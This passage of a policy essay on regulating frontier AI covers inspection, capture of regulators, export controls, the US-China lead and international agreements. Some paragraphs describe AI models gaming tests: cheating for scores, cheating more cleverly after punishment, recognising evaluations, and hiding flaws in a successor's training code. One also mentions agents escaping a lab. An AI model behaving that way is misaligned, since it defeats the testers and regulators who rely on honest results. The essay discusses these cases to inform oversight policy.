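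A law would have to define what access an evaluator gets. An evaluator with a desk and a staff pass may still be unable to run the newest model, as METR was at Anthropic, and the company that issues the pass can cancel it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids this problem by stationing its own employees at nuclear power plants as resident inspectors. They work beside the plant's staff every day, and the commission moves them to other sites after some years so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

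| Arrangement | Who chooses the inspector | Who may redact | Who can halt development |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission | The developer, in what it publishes; the Commission can demand the full information | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model on the EU market, but may have no power over internal work |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, if it uses one | The developer, with reasons | No outside body under this law |
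| Illinois SB 315 | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | No known power |
| White House Accord | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | The developer | The developer | The developer |

### When approval misleads

Inspection of this kind could make matters worse if it ends in a certificate. Westover and Sheffield doubt that anyone can reliably judge a model's future dangers, and they warn in Common Dreams of "a sort of safety-washing or regulatory capture".

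The argument depends on tests being less informative for AI than for other products that governments approve. Engineers understand why a car crumples, so a crash test at one speed is good evidence about what will happen at lower speeds. They have no comparable theory for predicting from a model's behaviour in a test how it will behave when it has more tools or more copies of itself, or when it detects that it is not being monitored.

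Drug approval is the usual model for an AI licence. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, defines approval regulation as a licence that depends at least partly on a minimum set of experiments, and warns that a simple copy of it would fit frontier AI badly. The Committee for Justice, an advocacy group that opposes approval regulation for AI, notes that even for drugs, clinical trials cannot prove safety for every person under every condition.

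Unlike a drug in a trial, an AI model may change its behaviour to pass a test. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes models that cheat to get high scores and sometimes respond to punishment by cheating more cleverly. Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, thinks developers cannot yet rely on any proposed fix. Training that removes every visible sign of bad behaviour might therefore leave a model that hides it better.

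Approval may be only weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models have a dangerous hidden aim, and that a test catches six of them and passes every safe model. The authority then approves 94 models, of which four are dangerous, so the chance that a model is dangerous falls from 10% before testing to about 4.3% after approval. If models learn to recognise the test and it catches only one of the ten, nine of the 99 approved models are dangerous, or about 9.1%. Companies would receive the same certificate in both cases, and might use it to justify giving their models more freedom.

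A failed test is still useful in this example because it stops a dangerous model. Officials should treat a failure as a reason to act and a pass as weak evidence of safety. They can also check facts that don't require a prediction, such as how long a company kept a new model out of research or whether a person approved its successor's training data. Westover and Sheffield's argument doesn't weaken these checks, and inspectors would have to enforce even the halt they favour in dangerous development.

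Officials can watch for signs that approval is no longer good evidence of a model's safety. For example, approved models may cause incidents about as often as untested ones, or behave worse when testers disguise the test as ordinary work. An authority that has never refused a model may be supervising very careful companies, but it should check whether its evaluators catch problems by planting faults in a few test models.

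### When companies shape their own oversight

Regulatory capture happens when an authority serves the companies it supervises instead of the public. It can begin before the authority exists, if those companies have too much influence over the law that creates it.

The current dispute is about a draft federal bill that Anthropic gave to congressional offices and Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer. The developer could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

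The judge could act only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. No other federal agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

These terms would be hard to apply to self-improvement. If a company lets a model build its successor, the model is not evading anyone's controls. If the model hides a flaw in the successor's training code, the harm may be months away, and a judge might not consider it imminent. By the time officials could prove the harm was imminent, the company might have finished the successor.

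The draft would also override state laws on public risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which could displace California's reports and Illinois's audits. In June, Anthropic wrote that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the draft bill would arguably make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Officials imposed the June export controls without first persuading a judge, which gives this objection some support. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, called the bill "astonishingly bad".

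Charlie Bullock of LawAI was milder at first. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by Mowshowitz, quotes him in October calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had offered. He thought it was weaker than the House's FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and the power to write detailed rules. He preferred its provisions on auditors, who would work continuously and have better access to information, but he also saw Fourth Amendment problems with those provisions.

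By 30 November Bullock was much harsher, writing that Anthropic's lobbying fitted a company that wanted to race towards self-improvement "with as little oversight from democratically accountable bodies as possible". His October comments are better evidence about the draft because they deal with its provisions, while his later claim is about motive, which is harder to establish.

Some of the weak provisions have an innocent explanation. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its best models in June, so the company has reason to fear officials who can close it down without a hearing. Bullock acknowledged in October that someone who took safety seriously might limit shutdown powers if they distrusted the president. A judge can guard against that abuse, but fear of it does not explain why the harm has to be imminent or why states should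 lose their own rules.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft was a basis for discussion and left out some things the company wanted, including ideas from Amodei's essay on pacing. In the statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino promised to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. According to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, he also agreed to reconsider the damage thresholds and propose ways to stop developers from choosing the most lenient auditor.

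Some critics attacked the bill from the other side. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that its definition of frontier models could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups. His objection is some evidence that the draft was not simply what the industry wanted.

Amodei has since said he will make advocating for his five principles a top priority, with states largely free to adopt stronger protections. Bullock suggests writing a strong bill based on the essay and asking Anthropic to publicly support or oppose it. Its response would be a fairer test of the company's position than either the essay or the draft.

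Companies other than Anthropic also have influence. An earlier draft of the June executive order gave the government 90 days to examine a model, rather than the final order's 30. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) cites a consultant who says Trump delayed signing the 90-day version after objections from industry figures, including Sacks. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Heavy lobbying does not prove capture, since companies and safety groups both lobby for rules they sincerely believe in.

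The authority's own conduct could show whether developers have too much influence over it. For example, strict evaluators might lose contracts while lenient ones keep theirs, or officials might accept more redactions in each successive report. The authority can reduce this influence by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on all developers. It could also bar inspectors for two years from joining any company they had inspected, though that might make scarce experts harder to recruit.

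### When officials cannot or will not act

Even an honest authority can fail if it lacks skill. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation gave far more detail about overriding state laws than about the measurement methods, thresholds and assessor institutions that everything else would depend on. Policymakers would have to develop most of these.

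The volume of work could also overwhelm a small office. Suppose companies report 20,000 incidents to an authority with 40 staff. If every staff member reviewed two reports a day, reading them all would take 250 working days, about a year, and nobody would have time to inspect a model. The authority would have to sort the reports by severity, read the most serious and sample the rest, which again takes people who can recognise an important failure in a routine log.

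The government had no established procedure to follow when it imposed export controls on Anthropic, which it lifted on 30 June after the company changed its model's safeguards. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* says the government "seemed to make up rules on the fly". The article proposes that elected leaders decide how much risk to tolerate and leave the handling of individual models to a formal process. Such a process would be fairer to companies, and officials could improve it after each case.

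Other officials have the power or the opportunity to act but do not want to. In Britain, AI minister Kanishka Narayan has said he will not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". According to *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026), Narayan argues that the country has already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacks the necessary data centres and its copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. Neither obstacle gives anyone the right to inspect an AI company, and a developer could remove both by building a data centre and licensing its training text.

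*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms of the White House Accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The government's framework for reviewing models under the June executive order is confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are applying a demanding standard or none.

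An authority that lacks skill tends to miss its own deadlines, leave technical posts empty and repeat the company's explanations in its decisions. If the authority is unwilling to act, it may have good staff whose warnings never lead to an order. A legislature can make both failures easier to see by requiring the authority to publish how many reports it received, how many models it tested and why it decided not to act. If the authority ignores a clear finding, the law could let state attorneys general ask a court to enforce the limit.

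### A joint select committee of Congress

The United States has no such authority yet, and several congressional committees claim some part of AI policy. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) proposes a single temporary committee, with members from both the House and the Senate, to deal with the danger of automated AI research. It argues that this danger is serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

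A single committee serving both chambers could hear the classified evidence and write one bill, so the House and Senate would be less likely to spend months reconciling two. Congress can create the committee by a resolution that does not need the president's signature. If the resolution gave it subpoena power, the committee could question company executives and demand unredacted reports before any new law passed.

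The joint select committee that Congress created in 2011 to reduce the federal deficit is a discouraging precedent. Congress guaranteed the committee's proposal a quick vote without amendments, but its 12 members, split equally between the parties, could not agree on one by the November deadline. Democrats could give themselves a majority on an AI committee once the new Congress begins, but the president could still veto any bill it wrote.

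## What one government can do alone

If Congress passed a strong law, American inspectors could enter the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. Most governments have no frontier developer to inspect, but they can still influence how companies build AI. How much influence they have depends on whether they control part of the chip supply or only buy the finished products.

### Hosts, suppliers and customers

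A host state, which has frontier developers on its territory, can inspect their offices, question their staff and punish their managers, so it can enforce rules on training and internal use. The United States and China host nearly all of these companies. California's law shows that a host does not have to be a national government.

A supplier state controls something that chipmakers or developers cannot easily get elsewhere. The clearest example is the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only company that builds the most advanced chipmaking machines. The Dutch government can block ASML from exporting a machine. It could also attach conditions to a sale, such as a requirement to report who buys the chips the machine makes. However, Dutch officials have no right to inspect a foreign developer.

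A customer state, such as Kenya, mainly uses the products. It can keep a model off its market until the developer meets conditions, as the EU can on a much larger scale. It can also set conditions on what the government itself buys. A health ministry, for example, could refuse to buy from any developer that does not let independent evaluators examine its internal models. This could influence how developers abroad use their models internally, which a rule about the product itself might not cover.

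Small customers have little leverage. Suppose a country provides 1% of a developer's €50 billion revenue. The developer would lose €500 million by refusing the country's conditions, and might prefer that to delaying its research. If 20 such countries used the same contract terms, the developer would risk €10 billion.

| Position | Example | Rules it can enforce | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
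| Host | United States | Tests before internal use, waiting periods, inspection | Developers abroad |
| Supplier | Netherlands | Export bans, conditions on sales | Chips already sold, smuggled or rented out |
| Customer | Kenya | Market access, terms of government contracts | Most internal use abroad, downloaded weights |

Some countries that lack frontier AI developers still have power over frontier AI because they host data centres. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, notes that the Chinese company ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. Chinese firms rent far more computing power in Malaysia and Singapore. The governments of these countries could require data centre owners to identify their tenants and report large training runs.

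### Export controls as a safety tool

The US and Dutch governments have blocked sales of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines to China since 2019. Since December 2024, US rules have also banned sales to China of the very fast memory that AI chips need. According to 80,000 Hours, China's leading chip designer, Huawei, could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year. 80,000 Hours also reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

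Chinese companies get around the controls mainly by renting. US rules stop Nvidia from selling them its best chips but don't stop foreign data centres from renting those chips to them. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. Companies also smuggle chips, though governments can reduce this. Malaysia began requiring export permits after Washington threatened to restrict shipments there, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

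Export controls slow a rival without making any developer more careful. They help with safety if the host state uses the extra time to test its own models and improve its safeguards. If its companies use that time only to build faster, the controls may protect their lead but do not reduce the risk of humans losing control of AI.

They also invite retaliation. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains that Beijing could restrict exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and that American data centres depend on Chinese components.

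The controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. Amodei wants to restrict China's access to chips while seeking its cooperation on safety. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called this contradictory in an interview with the state-run Global Times, republished in Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026). Both outlets have a political interest in the criticism, but Chinese negotiators may well agree with Xiang.

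### How long a lead would last

The most common objection to strict domestic rules is that they would give China the lead. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). If American developers waited while Chinese ones carried on, an authoritarian government might be the first to control the most powerful systems, and no American inspector could examine them.

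How serious this is depends on the size of the lead. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, as reported in WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at six and a half months. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says only that Chinese models lag by "several months or more".

If a rule delays each new generation of models and the rival does not slow down, dividing the lead by the delay gives the number of generations the lead will last:

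generations = lead ÷ delay per generation

With a lead of six to 12 months and a delay of two to three months, the answer is between two and six generations. To convert this to time, suppose both countries would normally produce a new generation every four months.

| Lead at the start | Delay per generation | Generations until the rival catches up | Time until the rival catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
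| 6 months | 3 months | 2 | 14 months |
| 6 months | 2 months | 3 | 18 months |
| 12 months | 3 months | 4 | 28 months |
| 12 months | 2 months | 6 | 36 months |

The objection is therefore weak against a short trial of a waiting period, but strong against a long one that nobody reviews. In the table's worst case, the rival catches up after 14 months, before a two-year law would expire. Since Amodei said "rarely more than", his 12 months is closer to a ceiling than to an average.

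Open-weight models leave less time. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of them were about four months behind the frontier. A delay of two to three months per generation would close that gap in one to two generations. The gap is shorter than the usual estimates for China, even though most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, possibly because researchers compared different models over different periods.

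A host government that keeps a dangerous ability from the public may gain only about four months to strengthen its defences before criminals can download a similar model.

### If the rival depends on the leader

The calculation assumes that China would keep its present pace if the United States slowed down. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that China probably would not. Chinese developers benefit from following closely behind American ones. They can copy methods that already work, buy training material after its price has fallen, and train their models on the answers of stronger ones, which is called distillation.

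The Institute for Progress estimates that leading US developers, with about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, should be about 13 months ahead. Distillation appears to let Chinese developers make up about six and a half of those months. ChinaTalk adds that developers often keep their best models internal, so comparing public releases may understate the US lead by about two months.

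If each month of American delay also delayed Chinese developers by half a month, a rule that delayed each generation by two to three months would shrink the lead by only one to one and a half months per generation. A lead of six to 12 months would then last four to 12 generations. The one-half figure is only illustrative, because nobody has observed such a slowdown.

A waiting period that covers only AI research best targets self-improvement, but it may use up the American lead faster than a rule that delays release. If American companies release their models later, Chinese developers have to wait for new answers to copy, so ChinaTalk expects the gap to hold steady or even widen. A research-only waiting period lets a company release its model at once, and Chinese developers could then copy it or use it for their own research while its American developer was still waiting.

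Better protection against copying would reduce this problem. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' reasoning and blocking suspicious requests has cut the data copiers collect by 90–99%. But the company expects people to find ways around these defences. And when a model writes software for customers, they have to be able to see the code, which a rival can test and learn from.

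Limits on computing power would also shrink the lead. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, each of its four doublings is worth about three and a quarter months. US developers would therefore lose about three and a quarter months of their lead if they gave up half their computing power, and about 14 months if they cut it to a twentieth. This rough estimate supports ChinaTalk's view that moderate limits would reduce the lead without eliminating it. It also suggests that a near-total halt by one country would be much riskier.

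The lead could also disappear suddenly if someone stole the weights of the best American model, so a country that slows down has even more reason to protect them.

### Careless rivals and the value of winning

A careful company faces the same problem within its own country, with less time to spare. Amodei says US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In October he wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. A law that binds every developer in the country removes this disadvantage. Some might try to move abroad, but they would need chips, data centres and staff there, and the country they were leaving could refuse to export the chips.

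Some critics doubt that a small lead is worth so much. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how slightly better models would lead to military domination, when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone assumes the US government would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all those factors.

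Bauschard's last question is especially relevant to existential risk. Being first helps a country if people can control the system. If they cannot, the country that wins the race may cause the disaster, and its own population will be no safer than its rival's. A government that worries about both a rival winning and people losing control of the system should give up some of its lead, as long as developers use the time to improve safeguards.

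### The September 2026 joint statement

Governments have begun to ask for joint rules. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It had 22 signatories: the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 20 countries:

- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
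- **Asia and the Middle East:** Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- **Elsewhere:** Australia, Canada, Kenya and South Africa

The statement recommends that companies adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. It also recommends that governments coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members, it says, should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

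The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed the statement at its launch. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that the statement is not binding and gives no thresholds. The statement also does not mention self-improvement or specify whether "deployment" includes internal use.

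The signatories could still do more than appeal to others. The Netherlands controls ASML's exports, and Norway and Singapore have data centres that Chinese companies use. Together with Germany, Canada and Australia, they buy a great deal of AI, so they could put the statement's testing demands into their government contracts without waiting for Washington or Beijing.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing, and China's own rules

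US and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in 2024. On 20 September 2026 they discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to The Jakarta Post. After Trump and Xi Jinping met later that week, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November.

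An incident channel between the US and China could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, US officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But the channel does not limit what either country builds. IFP recommends using the two countries' talks to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify that both sides follow them.

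China's main rules for generative AI apply at release. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. The rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese developer could let an unreleased model build its successor without triggering them.

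The Chinese government could probably change this quickly if it wanted to. When the US government approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip in January 2026, the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect the domestic chip industry. If it can persuade companies that are short of chips to refuse H200s, it could presumably also make those companies delay a training run.

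### Rules at home or a treaty first

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would not necessarily need an agreement with China to regulate. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially because China may not be able to push the frontier forward by itself.

Others think national rules cannot solve the central problem. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whichever country built it. On that view, a national ban would only change who causes the disaster, so an international ban is necessary. The Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign also wants binding international limits, though not necessarily a complete halt. In *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and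 Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), it asked governments to agree on these limits by the end of 2026.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, national rules will not be enough. Such rules could still delay the danger while governments negotiate, especially since they would slow the country that now leads in AI. National rules are more useful if the danger depends on how carefully a developer works, because every company that adopts better safeguards then reduces the risk.

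According to Kumari, Amodei thinks a treaty must either have strong verification or be narrow enough that a violation would not give one side a decisive military advantage. He thinks a ban on certain dangerous uses would be the easiest to agree on. Shared tests, a global standards body and a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves would be more ambitious. A broad limit on AI progress would be much harder, because each side could gain enormously by breaking it.

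Verification is difficult even within one country. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the company postponed its next training run, since the original and revised dates both come from its own documents. Chinese officials would have even less reason to believe an American promise. Brakel, who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between the two countries, and to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, without waiting for that deal (*We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

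Domestic rules could make a treaty easier to verify. A host country that already requires tamper-proof logs of large training runs could offer to open them to foreign inspectors if the other country did the same. Its officials will also have learned how companies try to evade the rules.

A legislature could also guard against losing the lead by requiring an independent review every six months. If the reviewers found that a foreign rival was less than three months behind and had not slowed down, the waiting period could shorten, but the tests and human review would continue. Developers would have a reason to exaggerate the rival's progress, so the reviewers would need to test foreign models themselves. This would be easy for models with published weights, but they would have to rely on intelligence agencies for secret models.
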